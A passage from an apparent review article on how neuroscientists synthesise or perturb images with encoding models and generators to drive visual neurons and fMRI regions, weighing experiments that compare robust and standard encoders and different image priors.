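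Chen and colleagues suggest that bright colours and textures in the generated images are responsible. Content could matter as well. A group of areas that respond to motion, including MT, instead responded more to photographs in both cases, perhaps because the photographs contained more whole bodies, groups of people and actions. To separate content from the effects of generation, researchers could pass the near-zero photographs through the generator without optimising them, then compare responses to the originals and the copies.

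That control would also help to interpret the amygdala results. If generated pictures slightly raise the amygdala's response whatever they show, comparing them with near-zero photographs will overstate how much one set raises the response and understate how much the other lowers it. This can't explain the clear difference between the two generated sets, since both came from the same generator. Gu and colleagues' synthetic images with average predictions provide a similar safeguard, because they share the generator's peculiarities with the images they are compared with.

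### Why the gains are smaller than in single neurons

In mouse V1 and macaque V4, optimised images usually evoked stronger responses than the natural images they were compared with. In people, responses to synthetic images were about as strong as responses to the top photographs in FFA1, the EBA and the amygdala, and weaker in VWFA1.

Effect sizes are hard to compare because the fMRI studies divide responses by a standard deviation that includes noise. If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, a difference of one standard deviation in the true responses shrinks to 0.45. Noise also makes a real advantage harder to detect, but it doesn't bias the comparison towards photographs over synthetic images.

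The photographs shown to people also did not have much higher predicted responses, relative to the average photograph, than those in the mouse and V4 experiments. If predictions were normally distributed, the top 40 of 72,000 photographs would average about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.7 for the single best of 5,000 in the mouse experiment and about 3.2 for the best seven of 5,000 in the V4 experiment.

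Averaging across neurons could explain the ties in FFA1 and the EBA. A good photograph of a face may already bring a face region's average response close to its maximum. The fine details that make one neuron fire much harder would then add little to the region's response, as in the example with ten groups. But averaging can't explain why photographs produced stronger responses than optimised images in VWFA1.

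Errors from using group-level encoders, which come from other people, affect both kinds of image because the same encoder selects the photographs and guides the synthesis. But they could hurt synthetic images more, because optimisation exploits errors more thoroughly than selection does. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Personalisation helped in some later face areas but not in FFA1, and Shinkle and Lescroart found similar responses with other people's encoders.

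Selecting stimuli with group-level encoders also works outside the face areas. Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2025), in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*, used encoders fitted to the NSD participants to choose photographs that would drive or suppress V1 and V4, together or in opposite directions. In six new people, seven of the eight intended changes were significant. The exception was V4's response to photographs meant to drive it while suppressing V1. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, used a model to find sentences that drove or suppressed language areas in new people.

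The explanation based on the generator applies only to synthetic images, and it accounts best for the result in VWFA1. Gu and colleagues set their generator to favour realism over variety so that its images would stay close to the photographs used for fitting. This makes the predictions more trustworthy but leaves less room to find an image more effective than a photograph.

Encoders can lose accuracy on unfamiliar images. Gifford and colleagues' encoders explained 78% of the explainable variance in V1 for photographs, but 61% for the artificial images in NSD-synthetic. In V4, they explained 53% for photographs and 39% for the artificial images. Gu and colleagues used synthetic images that were much closer to photographs, and their encoders predicted responses to synthetic and natural images about equally well (p = 0.11 for the difference). Encoder error is more likely to be a problem in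 the amygdala, where the signal is weak.

Chen and colleagues' computer analysis of the NSD participants gives a further hint that optimisation can exaggerate a preference. An image classifier labelled 85% of the top generated images for the FFA as faces, compared with 60% of the photographs with the highest predicted responses and 46% of those with the highest measured responses. Noise in the scans must explain part of the gap, because it lets some less effective photographs into the last group. The classifier also had to choose a single label for each image, so it may have counted some pictures of people as bodies.

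Gu and colleagues suggest that their weaker effects may come partly from computing the images in advance instead of adjusting them during the scan. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mouse MEIs were also computed before the test session and still drove their neurons well. However, the mouse encoders were trained on responses from the same neurons they were later tested on.

Comparing the predicted advantage of synthetic images with the measured one would help to separate these explanations. If an encoder predicts clearly stronger responses to the synthetic images than to the best photographs, but the scans reliably show equal responses, the encoder is wrong about at least one of the two sets. If the encoder also predicts equal responses, either the region's average response can't rise much further or the generator can't produce images that evoke a stronger one. Repeating the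 search with a less restrictive generator and scanning people as they view the new images could show which explanation is right.

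## Experiments that set equally accurate encoders against each other

In most of the recordings so far, researchers compared an optimised image with photographs. They can also compare it with an image that a different encoder produced for the same neuron. If both encoders were trained on the same recordings and predict the neuron's responses to new photographs equally well, researchers can't use accuracy to choose between the two images and have to measure the neuron's response to each.

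Write f̂_A and f̂_B for the two predictions and e_A and e_B for their errors. The neuron's true response is the same in both cases, so it cancels:

f̂_A(x) − f̂_B(x) = e_A(x) − e_B(x)

If encoder A predicts 60 spikes per second for an image and encoder B predicts 20, at least one of them must be wrong by 20 or more, whatever the neuron's real response is. Recording that response shows which encoder is further off.

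Two encoders could produce different-looking images for the same neuron and both be right, because a neuron may respond equally well to several images. It is therefore safest to compare each encoder's predictions with the neuron's actual responses.

Photographs can't show which of two encoders, A or B, better describes a neuron when both make nearly the same predictions for them. Suppose A's predictions correlate at 0.8 with the neuron's responses and at 0.99 with B's predictions. B's correlation with the neuron must then be between 0.71 and 0.88, so the two encoders will look about equally good. On images for which their predictions are uncorrelated, B's correlation with the neuron could be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6 while A's was still 0.8.

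### Altering a photograph in eleven steps

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one, trained to keep its output stable under adversarial perturbations. They recorded from face patches, clusters of face-selective neurons in IT, in two macaques and fitted both encoders to the responses to 800 photographs. At many recording sites, the two encoders explained almost the same share of the variance in responses to new photographs.

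The researchers then used feature accentuation, which starts from a photograph instead of noise and changes it until the encoder's prediction reaches a chosen value. For each of the five most reliable sites, they took ten photographs and used each encoder to make a series of 11 versions of each photograph. Within a series, the predicted responses rose in regular steps from below the response to the original photograph to above it. They showed all the images to the monkey the next day. The method uses no generative network, so a generator can't explain any difference between the two encoders' sets.

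The neurons' firing followed the intended steps closely with the robust encoder's images, with an average correlation of 0.855 in the first monkey and 0.711 in the second. With the standard encoder's images, the correlations were 0.470 and 0.308. Accuracy on photographs alone would not have revealed this difference.

Firing still tended to rise when the standard encoder predicted a rise. The correlations don't show how large the changes were. Firing could follow the steps closely while increasing by only a few spikes per second, and Prince and colleagues report no firing rates. Their result therefore shows that the robust encoder gives finer control, but not that its images make the neurons fire more than the best photographs do.

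The researchers saw that the robust encoder's images had mostly strengthened the contours of faces, while the standard encoder's had relied more on hair and fur. This fits what one would expect of face patches, but it is the researchers' own impression.

A very faint change to an image can greatly shift a standard network's output, so the standard encoder may have reached its targets with weaker alterations, giving the neurons less to respond to. It would still have been wrong, because it predicted large changes in firing. But the experiment then wouldn't prove that hair and fur are irrelevant to these neurons, since a stronger change to the hair and fur might have had an effect. Matching the two series for the overall change in pixel values would settle this.

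### Images on which the encoders disagree

A more direct test uses controversial stimuli, images chosen because two models disagree about them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced the term in 2020. They synthesised pictures that different networks put into different categories, then asked people what they saw.

Prince and colleagues made images for which one encoder predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust encoder's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses, and results from the second monkey were consistent with this. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that images that raised the standard encoder's prediction and lowered the robust encoder's made the neurons fire less, while images that did the opposite made them fire more.

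Why this is informative becomes clear if each prediction is split into a part s that the encoders share and a part that only one of them has:

f̂_standard = s + a

f̂_robust = s + b

We can write the neuron's true response as s + αa + βb, where s is what the two encoders' predictions share, b is what is unique to the robust encoder, and a is what is unique to the other. Photographs mostly test s. A controversial image tests the difference between the encoders by raising a and lowering b, or the reverse. If it raises a and lowers b by the same amount d, leaving s unchanged, the response changes by (α − β)d. The firing fell, so β is larger than α, and the neuron depends more on what is unique to the robust encoder.

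Wang calls the features unique to the standard encoder more spurious. The comparison supports this, but α could still be well above zero. To show that those features have no effect, one would have to vary a while holding b constant.

### More backbones and more brain areas

Two versions of one network give only limited support for a general claim about robust training. In November 2025, Wang presented a larger experiment with five macaques, ten backbones and recordings from V3 (which precedes V4), V4 and anterior IT. The backbones included AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, which have a quite different architecture. Each encoder again produced images at 11 target levels from ten photographs.

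All the encoders except AlexNet predicted responses to photographs about equally well, but their altered images looked very different. Only the images from the robust ResNet and the robust transformer consistently changed the neurons' responses as intended, so the benefit of robust training isn't limited to ResNet-50. The correlation exceeded 0.8 only on the best channels.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports two more findings from this work. Encoders that failed to control neurons tended to make very fine-grained changes to the image, which had little effect. More surprisingly, some of them could still predict which of the other encoders' images would work.

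Wang and colleagues explain both findings with one mechanism, using a simplified linear theory. It is a version of the earlier argument about features that hardly vary in photographs. In that example, the neuron used only feature 1, but the encoder's wrong weight on feature 3 led the search to a poor image. If a better encoder supplies images that differ in feature 1 and leave feature 3 near zero, the wrong weight has almost no effect and the original encoder's predictions are nearly right. Fine detail corresponds to feature 3 because it varies little across photographs, so the encoder's weights on it are poorly determined.

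It also affects how to interpret a score from a second encoder. The second encoder's high score for the first encoder's image may be accurate even if the second encoder would generate poor images itself. Having each encoder score the other's images is therefore more informative than scoring in one direction only.

### The same test with sounds in people

The closest equivalent in people is a study of hearing, *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025). The researchers compared a standard network trained to recognise spoken words with a robust version of it. They fitted encoders to fMRI responses from 30 people who had listened to natural sounds.

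Both encoders predicted brain responses to new natural sounds about equally well. Their predictions correlated with each other almost as strongly as those of one network fitted twice to different sets of sounds, so the brain data gave little basis for choosing between them.

An fMRI experiment can't include a separate set of sounds for each of thousands of voxels, so the researchers synthesised one set that would separate the encoders everywhere. They adjusted the sounds to minimise

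L = Σᵢ [ cov(f̂_S,ᵢ, f̂_R,ᵢ)² + ½(var f̂_S,ᵢ − Vᵢ)² + ½(var f̂_R,ᵢ − Vᵢ)² ]

where f̂_S,ᵢ and f̂_R,ᵢ are the standard and robust encoders' predictions for voxel i. The covariance term makes the two sets of predictions unrelated. The other terms push the variance of each towards a high target Vᵢ, five times its value for natural sounds, so that the predicted differences stand out from the noise of the scanner.

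Skrill and colleagues then scanned six new people. The robust encoder was slightly more accurate for the synthesised sounds than for natural ones, while the standard encoder's accuracy fell to nearly zero. They attribute the small rise to the larger variance. The larger variance can't explain the standard encoder's failure, because they had raised the variance of its predictions too. A later version of the work, *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2026), reports a substantial advantage for the robust encoder in every auditory region tested.

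The sounds were designed to separate the encoders, not to produce the strongest response, so the study doesn't identify any region's preferred sound. It does show that the advantage of robust training extends to people and to responses averaged over whole voxels. No study in this line of work has yet run a comparable test on the FFA.

### Perturbations too small to see

McNeal and Ratan Murty looked for disagreement right beside ordinary photographs. They built encoders of the FFA, PPA and EBA from 14 pretrained networks, and further encoders from ResNet-50s trained to different degrees of robustness. All learned from the fMRI responses of four participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset. For each photograph x, the researchers searched for the small change δ that would move the prediction most:

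s(x) = max |f̂(x + δ) − f̂(x)|, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, and ε is the largest value allowed for it. In most tests ε was 5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by about 0.013, or roughly three of the 255 brightness steps on a screen. A pilot experiment suggested that people couldn't see changes of this size.

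Encoders built on different networks were almost equally accurate on photographs but differed in their sensitivity to perturbations. All the standard encoders were highly sensitive, even at ε = 1, while the robust ones were much more stable. In one example, a perturbation pushed the predicted FFA response to a photograph of a face well outside its expected range, but a shuffled version of the same perturbation had little or no effect.

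McNeal and Ratan Murty tested whether the encoders were sensitive to the same changes by computing a perturbation for one encoder and applying it to the others. Perturbations made for one standard encoder had little effect on the others. Perturbations made for robust encoders transferred better, though they still worked best on the encoder they were made for.

Some of that better transfer may be due to similarity among the robust networks, which all had the same architecture and learning rule, while the standard networks varied. The effect of robust perturbations on standard encoders is more informative, because the architectures differ.

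The researchers next fixed the size of the effect and increased the perturbation until it produced that effect. Robust encoders needed much larger changes, which were meaningful to a human viewer. Raising the predicted FFA response made a picture more face-like, and lowering it made the picture less face-like. For the PPA, the changes turned people into parts of the background or erased the scenery. These perturbations also transferred more reliably to other encoders, and noise of the same size did not fully reproduce the effect. With standard encoders, even the most stable one, the picture did not visibly change.

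According to *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, robust training made encoders worse at predicting brain responses to ordinary images. Sparse readouts, which give most features no weight, made encoders more stable without reducing this accuracy. Some of the fragility therefore comes from how the readout is fitted, and a robust backbone isn't the only way to reduce it.

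### How sensitive real neurons are

McNeal and Ratan Murty assumed that the brain is stable under small, irrelevant changes, and reasoned that a change nobody can see should therefore hardly alter a good encoder's response. They didn't measure brain responses to the perturbed images, and an earlier experiment gives reason to doubt the assumption, at least for IT.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, computed adversarial perturbations for recording sites in a macaque's IT cortex. They began with a robust ResNet-50 and, for each site, looked for the perturbation that the network predicted would change the site's firing most, in either direction. They showed the monkey the original and perturbed photographs, retrained the whole network on the responses and repeated the process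 over six days. Between the second and last days, the effect of perturbations of size 1 grew 2.7-fold.

Noise could easily exaggerate such an effect, because two noisy measurements always differ. Guo and colleagues avoided this by counting a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model predicted and negative if it went the other way.

They divided each site's change in response by the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary photographs, and did the same for units near the output of artificial networks. The 21 IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks.

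The comparison with the robust networks is more secure than the comparison with the standard one. The experimenters could compute the worst perturbation for an artificial unit accurately enough, but they had only an approximate model of a neuron, so the neuron's figure is a lower bound. Better perturbations could narrow the gap with the standard network, but they could only widen the gap with the robust ones.

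People saw an original image and a version with a perturbation of size 1, each for a tenth of a second. They judged correctly whether the two were identical only 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were right 97% of the time when the two pictures were plainly different, so they were paying attention. The IT sites still responded to perturbations of this size. A large shift in an encoder's prediction after an invisible change therefore does not by itself show that the encoder is wrong, since a neuron's response may shift too. We also need to test whether the neuron's response shifts by as much, and whether the same changes cause it.

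If the neurons in an FFA voxel are each sensitive to a different faint pattern, one perturbation will hardly change their average response, and the large shifts that the standard encoders predict would be wrong. If the neurons are sensitive to similar patterns, the perturbation could still change the average. Scanning people while they view the perturbed photographs would show which is true, and McNeal and Ratan Murty propose such experiments.

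The monkey results also weaken any check that relies on what an image looks like. For each of 17 sites, Guo and colleagues took photographs from the category that drew the weakest response, such as dogs, and perturbed them to raise the response. On average, a perturbation of size 4.0 was enough to match the response to the site's preferred category. At size 10, the sites fired at 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for photographs of the preferred category. Most of these perturbed images still didn't look like the preferred category, so someone judging by eye would have rejected them despite the strong responses they produced.

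The study also gives some independent support for robust backbones. To choose their starting network, Guo and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained to different degrees of robustness. They measured each network's similarity to IT, its accuracy in predicting IT responses and the effect of its perturbations on the neurons. The same robust network did best on all three measures, but the perturbations seemed to separate the candidates most clearly.

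### Metamers and human perception

A model metamer is a synthesised image that produces almost the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a given photograph, whatever it looks like to a person. It is roughly the reverse of an adversarial perturbation. Feather, Leclerc, Mądry and McDermott tested such images on people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023).

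Metamers made from the late layers of networks were often completely unrecognisable. Changes to the networks, including adversarial training, made the metamers easier to recognise but didn't eliminate the difference from human perception. Other networks also tended not to recognise the metamers that people couldn't, which suggests that each network is insensitive to some image differences that other networks respond to.

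An encoder's readout receives only the features of its layer. If a face and an unrecognisable pattern produce the same features, every encoder built on that layer will predict the same FFA response to both, however many recordings are used to fit it. The evidence comes from what people could recognise, so it doesn't show how the FFA responds to the pattern. But if the FFA responds less to the pattern than to the face, no choice of readout weights could correct the error.

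### Whether the images restate what ResNet-50 already knows

The V4 experiment at Baylor College of Medicine (Willeke et al., *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*) used a single backbone, a robust ResNet-50. In *eLife*'s public reviews, reviewers objected to the claim that V4 and artificial networks encode images in similar ways. One called it "a bit circular" to model V4 with such a network and then find that V4's groups of MEIs look like those in artificial vision. Another asked whether the network was "just re-stating what it already knows".

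The reviewers suggested repeating the analysis with other backbones, such as vision transformers or networks trained without labels, to see whether the same groups of MEIs appear. They also suggested looking for those groups in ResNet-50 before fitting it to V4. A further control would be to compute images from the network with random readout weights. If eyes, fur and grids turned up in the same proportions, the groups would provide little information about V4.

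The reviewer also questioned the finding that neurons along one probe have similar MEIs. The contacts on a probe share electrical connections, which could make neighbouring neurons seem more alike than they are. The reviewer suggested measuring how much the neurons' responses vary together when the monkey sees the same image repeatedly. The article is listed as not revised and includes no reply from Willeke et al.

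The team's closed-loop test answers part of the objection. The MEIs drove 55 neurons more strongly than closely matched photographs did, which would be hard to explain if the MEIs reflected only ResNet-50's own biases. The IT recordings also mildly support the choice of a robust network. But the test didn't compare the MEIs with images from another backbone. A transformer might have produced different MEIs that worked just as well, or better, and the 17 groups might then have looked different. An MEI that contains enough of what a neuron responds to can be effective even if much of its appearance comes from the network.

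Karantzas and colleagues faced a similar problem, since their V4 encoder also used a robust ResNet-50. They acknowledge that their conclusions rely heavily on computer analyses, but defend them partly by noting that their second encoder, which had no pretrained backbone, also gave extreme predictions for the same images. This agreement supports their conclusions, but Wang and colleagues found that an encoder can correctly predict which of another encoder's images are effective without being able to produce effective images itself. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the second encoder would arrive at the same features.

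The missing step is to run the search with both encoders and show each neuron both MEIs in the same session. Suppose the ResNet-50 image for a V4 neuron looks like an eye and the other encoder's image is a plain dark disc inside a ring. If the neuron responds equally to both, the details that make the first image look like an eye probably came from the network. If the neuron fires clearly more to the eye, at least some of those details affect its response.

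## Experiments that change the image generator or the constraints

Comparing two encoders shows how much an optimised image depends on the encoder. To test the effect of the image prior, researchers can keep the encoder or the neuron fixed and change the limits on the search.

If the prior is too weak, the search can fill an image with fine texture that hardly changes the prediction, as happened when Bladon and Bent allowed colour in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. If it is strong, a face may appear in an image for the FFA only because the generator draws faces readily. Adjusting the strength of the prior doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the search maximises

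f̂(x) + λ log p(x)

where f̂(x) is the predicted response, p(x) is the probability of the image under the prior and λ is the prior's strength. The neuron responds to a dark ring, and the search can reach three images:

| Image | Predicted response | True response | log p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine texture | 10 | 2 | −50 |
| Dark ring on grey | 6 | 6 | −12 |
| Face with ring-like eyes | 6 | 6 | −5 |

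The optimisation selects the texture if λ is below about 0.09 and the face if λ is higher. The plain ring would be the most informative result, but the optimisation never selects it, because the face has the same predicted response and is more probable.

### Smoothness penalties and other weak limits

A smoothness penalty suppresses fine texture without favouring any particular object.

Shinkle and Lescroart used similarly weak constraints, mainly random shifts and rotations, to make images for single voxels as well as whole regions. Images for voxels in the upper part of left V2 had high-contrast patches at the lower right, and images for voxels in the lower part of right V2 had them at the upper left. These are the parts of the visual field to which those voxels should respond. The constraints did not favour different corners for different voxels, so the difference must come from the fitted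 weights.

Images optimised for a group of voxels just behind the PPA contained shapes like upright bodies. Shinkle and Lescroart consider this a new observation that needs an experiment. Their constraints on the search can't have produced these shapes, but the backbone could have.

### NeuroGen and the dogs in the face areas

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. BigGAN, the GAN used in the scans of the FFA and EBA described earlier, was trained on ImageNet. It takes an object category and a list of random numbers that control details such as pose and size.

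Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroGen*, searched BigGAN's images in two stages. They first generated 100 images from each of the 1,000 categories and kept the ten categories with the highest average predicted response. Within each of these, they adjusted the random numbers z by gradient ascent to maximise

f̂(G(c, z)) − 0.001‖z‖

where c is the category and G is the generator. They kept the best image from each of the ten categories. The ten images therefore couldn't all show the same kind of object unless several categories happened to contain it.

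They did this for five face areas in up to eight people. Of the 350 resulting images, 219 showed human faces and 96 showed dogs. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, Meenakshi Khosla and Leila Wehbe offer a possible explanation: ImageNet has 120 categories for dog breeds but none for people. NeuroGen could generate a human face only through a category such as "groom" or "bow tie".

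Dogs make up 12% of the categories but 27% of the images, so the number of dog categories can't be the whole explanation. The encoders must have given dog images high scores. Their AlexNet backbone was also trained on ImageNet, so it may have contributed too.

For each face area in each person, Gu and colleagues compared the measured responses to photographs of dogs and of people. This measured preference correlated at 0.67 with the balance of dogs and people in the area's ten synthetic images. The encoders had learned from most of the same scans, so this isn't an independent test, but it suggests that the differences in this balance between areas came from the recordings. A face area whose synthetic images show mostly dogs may respond relatively well to dogs, but a dog isn't necessarily its best stimulus.

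### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. In *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration*, Luo, Wehbe and colleagues (2023) introduced BrainDiVE, which uses an encoder to steer this process. At each of 50 steps, the encoder's gradient pushes the unfinished picture towards a higher predicted response, while the diffusion model keeps the picture similar to its training images. They gave the diffusion model no text prompt. It had learned from a web collection more than a thousand times larger than ImageNet, so BrainDiVE isn't limited to ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

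For the FFA, BrainDiVE produced mainly human faces, while NeuroGen's images contained more animal faces. Both methods used responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset, so the content of an image for the FFA depends on the method. But the comparison doesn't isolate the generator, because BrainDiVE's encoder used CLIP features and NeuroGen's used AlexNet.

Luo and colleagues also used CLIP to sort images for face-selective voxels into five categories. In two participants, CLIP labelled 61–70% of the highest-scoring generated images as faces, compared with 40–45% of the photographs that had evoked the strongest responses. Noise in the scans lowers the percentage for photographs. The percentage for generated images may be too high because the encoder and the classifier were both CLIP networks trained on the same web collection. Luo and colleagues say new scans are needed to find out whether the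 generated images activate their target areas.

García Cerdas, Sartzetaki and colleagues (2025), in *BrainACTIV*, started from a photograph instead of pure noise. They moved its CLIP features towards the encoder's preferred direction, then had a diffusion model redraw a partly noised copy of the photograph. The copy preserved much of the layout. The altered pictures differed from their originals by about 0.27 on a scale of perceptual difference, compared with 0.55 for random pairs of photographs.

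They argue that any change from the original must come from the attempt to raise or lower the response, not from chance in the generator. But the original photograph never passes through the diffusion model, so redrawing alone could cause some changes. As in the amygdala experiment, changes that appear whether the goal is to raise or lower the response would probably come from the generator.

The target features can also introduce a bias. García Cerdas and colleagues replaced the encoder's preferred direction with a weighted average of features from 400,000 web images, so that the target would resemble the features of a real picture. Pictures generated for the visual word-form area then showed food and tools as well as text. The researchers warn that this step favours objects that often have a preferred feature, so a preference for small things, for example, could produce pictures of food.

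García Cerdas and colleagues tested six regions, and two encoders without CLIP features predicted the intended rises and falls in all of them. Zhao and colleagues later found that an encoder often predicted a rise for images meant to lower the response. Neither group scanned people viewing the images, so it is unclear which predictions are right.

### The same neuron with two generators

Wang and Ponce avoided encoder errors by using recorded activity to guide two generators at once, BigGAN and DeePSim. DeePSim, the generator from Ponce's earlier macaque searches, usually produces patches of colour, curves and texture without complete objects.

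Before using the two generators on neurons, Wang and Ponce tested how closely each could reproduce 101 photographs. The median pixel correlation between original and copy was 0.89 for DeePSim and 0.60 for BigGAN. BigGAN often matched the overall colours but put a single human-like figure in the centre, whatever the photograph showed. No neuron was involved, so the figure must have come from the generator.

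They then recorded from electrodes in V1, V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT) of two macaques. Most of the signals came from small clusters of neurons rather than single cells. In each session, responses from one site guided two searches, one using DeePSim and the other BigGAN. The images from both were mixed so that changes in the animal's alertness would affect both searches. Each image's score was the site's average firing from 50 to 200 milliseconds after it appeared. Wang and Ponce ran 170 paired searches and kept 154, excluding sessions that were unstable or too short.

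A search succeeded if firing in its best two consecutive batches was significantly higher than in its first two (p < 0.01).

| Area | Successful DeePSim searches | Successful BigGAN searches | Firing at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Higher for DeePSim |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 | Higher for DeePSim |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 | No significant difference |

The success counts alone could understate BigGAN's performance, because its first images usually evoked more firing than DeePSim's and so left less room for improvement. Comparing the final responses avoids this problem and shows the same pattern. In sessions where both searches succeeded under a looser criterion (p < 0.05), the final V4 responses averaged 90% of the site's maximum with DeePSim and 78% with BigGAN. In PIT, both averaged 82%.

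Searches with BigGAN found no image that clearly improved on the starting ones in V1, although searches with DeePSim found one at every site. When a search fails, the cause may be the generator rather than the neuron or the encoder.

### How similar the paired images were

For one PIT site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature standing on grass. The two final images evoked about the same firing. Wang and Ponce point to a curved edge in both images, which forms the bird's neck in the BigGAN image. At another PIT site, both images had an orange-red patch in the same place but looked quite different elsewhere.

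They conclude that the neurons respond to local features that can appear in many different objects. The examples fit this conclusion well, but the measurements across all the sites show only a weak effect.

Wang and Ponce compared features across the whole image using a robust ResNet-50. On a scale where 1 means identical features, the average similarity was 0.414 for two images from the same session and 0.397 for two from different sessions. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the standard deviation within each group was about 0.08. If the scores are roughly normal, a same-session pair would be more similar than a different-session pair only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

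Wang and Ponce also fitted a model to each search and used it to compute an image that emphasised the important features. The similarities rose to 0.539 and 0.521, but the gap stayed about the same.

For each search, the researchers mapped which parts of the images best predicted the site's firing. The two maps for the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for maps from different sites. This supports the idea that a limited part of each image matters. But both searches used the same receptive field, so the maps could overlap even if the site responded to a different feature in each image.

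The most relevant measurement compares the features in the most important part of the image that predicted firing. The median correlation was 0.034 for the same site and 0.003 for different sites.

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but some could arise even if the images don't share a preferred feature. Images from the same session always came from the same brain area, while the comparison pairs for whole-image similarity could include one image from V1 and one from PIT. Comparing sites in the same area with similar receptive fields would be fairer.

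Low similarity scores also don't rule out a shared feature. If two images share one small patch and differ everywhere else, comparing the whole images will mostly measure the differences. The evidence therefore supports some shared local content across the recorded sites but can't establish this for any one site. Some sites may respond to two unrelated features, especially if they combine signals from several neurons.

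### Why the bird is not the neuron's preference

BigGAN can hardly draw an isolated curved edge, so it has to draw an object that contains one, such as a whole bird for the curve of its neck. In *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons "Want"* (John, 2026), Wang warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can be useful but can also be "a trap".

The DeePSim image gives some evidence that the bird is unnecessary. Suppose the response is

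r = w₁c + w₂b

where c is the strength of the curve, b is 1 if there is a bird and 0 if not, and w₁ and w₂ are the neuron's weights. If both images show the curve at full strength and evoke the same response, w₂ must be zero. But if BigGAN draws the curve at only 80% of full strength, equal responses mean that w₂ is 0.2w₁, so the bird does contribute. Equal firing shows that the neuron can respond strongly without a bird, not that the bird has no effect.

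In further sessions, which included two more monkeys, Wang and Ponce gradually changed the final BigGAN images along different directions in the generator's code. After searches that had raised firing strongly, 342 of 660 directions significantly affected the response. The other 318 changed the picture without a detectable effect, but the monkeys saw each version only five to seven times, so the experiment could have missed small effects. A viewer cannot tell from the final image which features could change without affecting the neuron.

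The same caution applies to NeuroGen's dogs. A dog's face has dark, round eyes and a central nose, and a face area in the brain might respond to any of these. BigGAN can draw these features in many ways as part of a dog, but in few ways on their own.

### Later responses to objects, and a difference from artificial networks

The average responses in PIT were equal, but their timing differed. The optimised DeePSim images evoked more firing from 50 to 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, and the BigGAN images evoked more from 110 milliseconds onwards. In V4, DeePSim's advantage lasted until about 110 milliseconds, after which the responses were about equal.

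Wang and Ponce interpret the PIT result as a shift towards objects later in the response. If so, the rest of the bird may matter, but only to the later part of the response. However, the two generators' images also differ in contrast, colour and sharpness, which could affect the timing. Showing PIT neurons the BigGAN images with their parts rearranged would help separate the effect of a whole object from that of these simpler properties.

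Wang and Ponce optimised images for units in several artificial networks, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50. DeePSim's images produced higher activations than BigGAN's in every layer, even the final one, whose units represent object categories. In one set of 97,730 optimisations, the median activation was 5.22 with DeePSim and 1.12 with BigGAN. The gap narrowed in the deepest layers but, unlike in PIT, did not close.

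They conclude that current networks don't capture the flexibility of PIT neurons. A simpler explanation for part of the difference may be that neurons have a maximum firing rate, while many artificial units have no upper limit. If images from both generators drove a neuron close to its maximum, its responses to them would look equal. The result is still a reason for caution with encoders built on these networks, which may predict too large an advantage for texture-like images in PIT.

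Wang and Ponce acknowledge that DeePSim and BigGAN also differ in architecture and training, and that they did not test which difference matters. BigGAN might be harder to steer, but that alone should have given DeePSim a similar advantage in all three areas, and its advantage disappeared in PIT.

### Images for single voxels without a generator

Khosla and Wehbe removed both the generator and the pretrained backbone. They trained networks from random weights only to predict fMRI responses from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Each network covered one of four regions: the FFA, the EBA, the visual word-form area or the retrosplenial cortex. They then optimised images for individual voxels, starting each image from random noise. The only constraint was a small random shift, rotation and change of size before each of the 512 steps.

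The images for FFA voxels contained large and small circles arranged somewhat like faces. Images for the EBA had long, curved shapes, those for the word-form area had strokes resembling parts of letters, and those for the retrosplenial cortex had straight-edged, window-like shapes. The method was the same for every region, so these differences must come from the recordings. The network's design could still have influenced the shapes. For example, it computes each feature at eight orientations, which might make circular patterns more likely.

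Khosla and Wehbe also applied the GAN methods of Ratan Murty and colleagues and of Gu and colleagues to their own encoders. This comparison is better controlled than the one between BrainDiVE and NeuroGen because only the prior changed. The GAN images were easier to recognise and again matched each region's known preference. This agreement makes it unlikely that the GAN alone produced the preference for faces, but it doesn't show which parts of a face matter.

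They consider both kinds of image useful, but argue that a generator can favour complex objects and common categories regardless of what the voxel responds to. They say their own method avoids such biases because it doesn't depend on pretrained datasets. It does avoid biases from ImageNet, but its networks could still have learned biases from the photographs shown in the scanner.

Khosla and Wehbe did not scan anyone viewing the synthesised images. They checked their encoders in other ways:

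- **New photographs.** The correlation between predicted and measured responses reached about 65% of the noise ceiling, similar to an encoder built on AlexNet.
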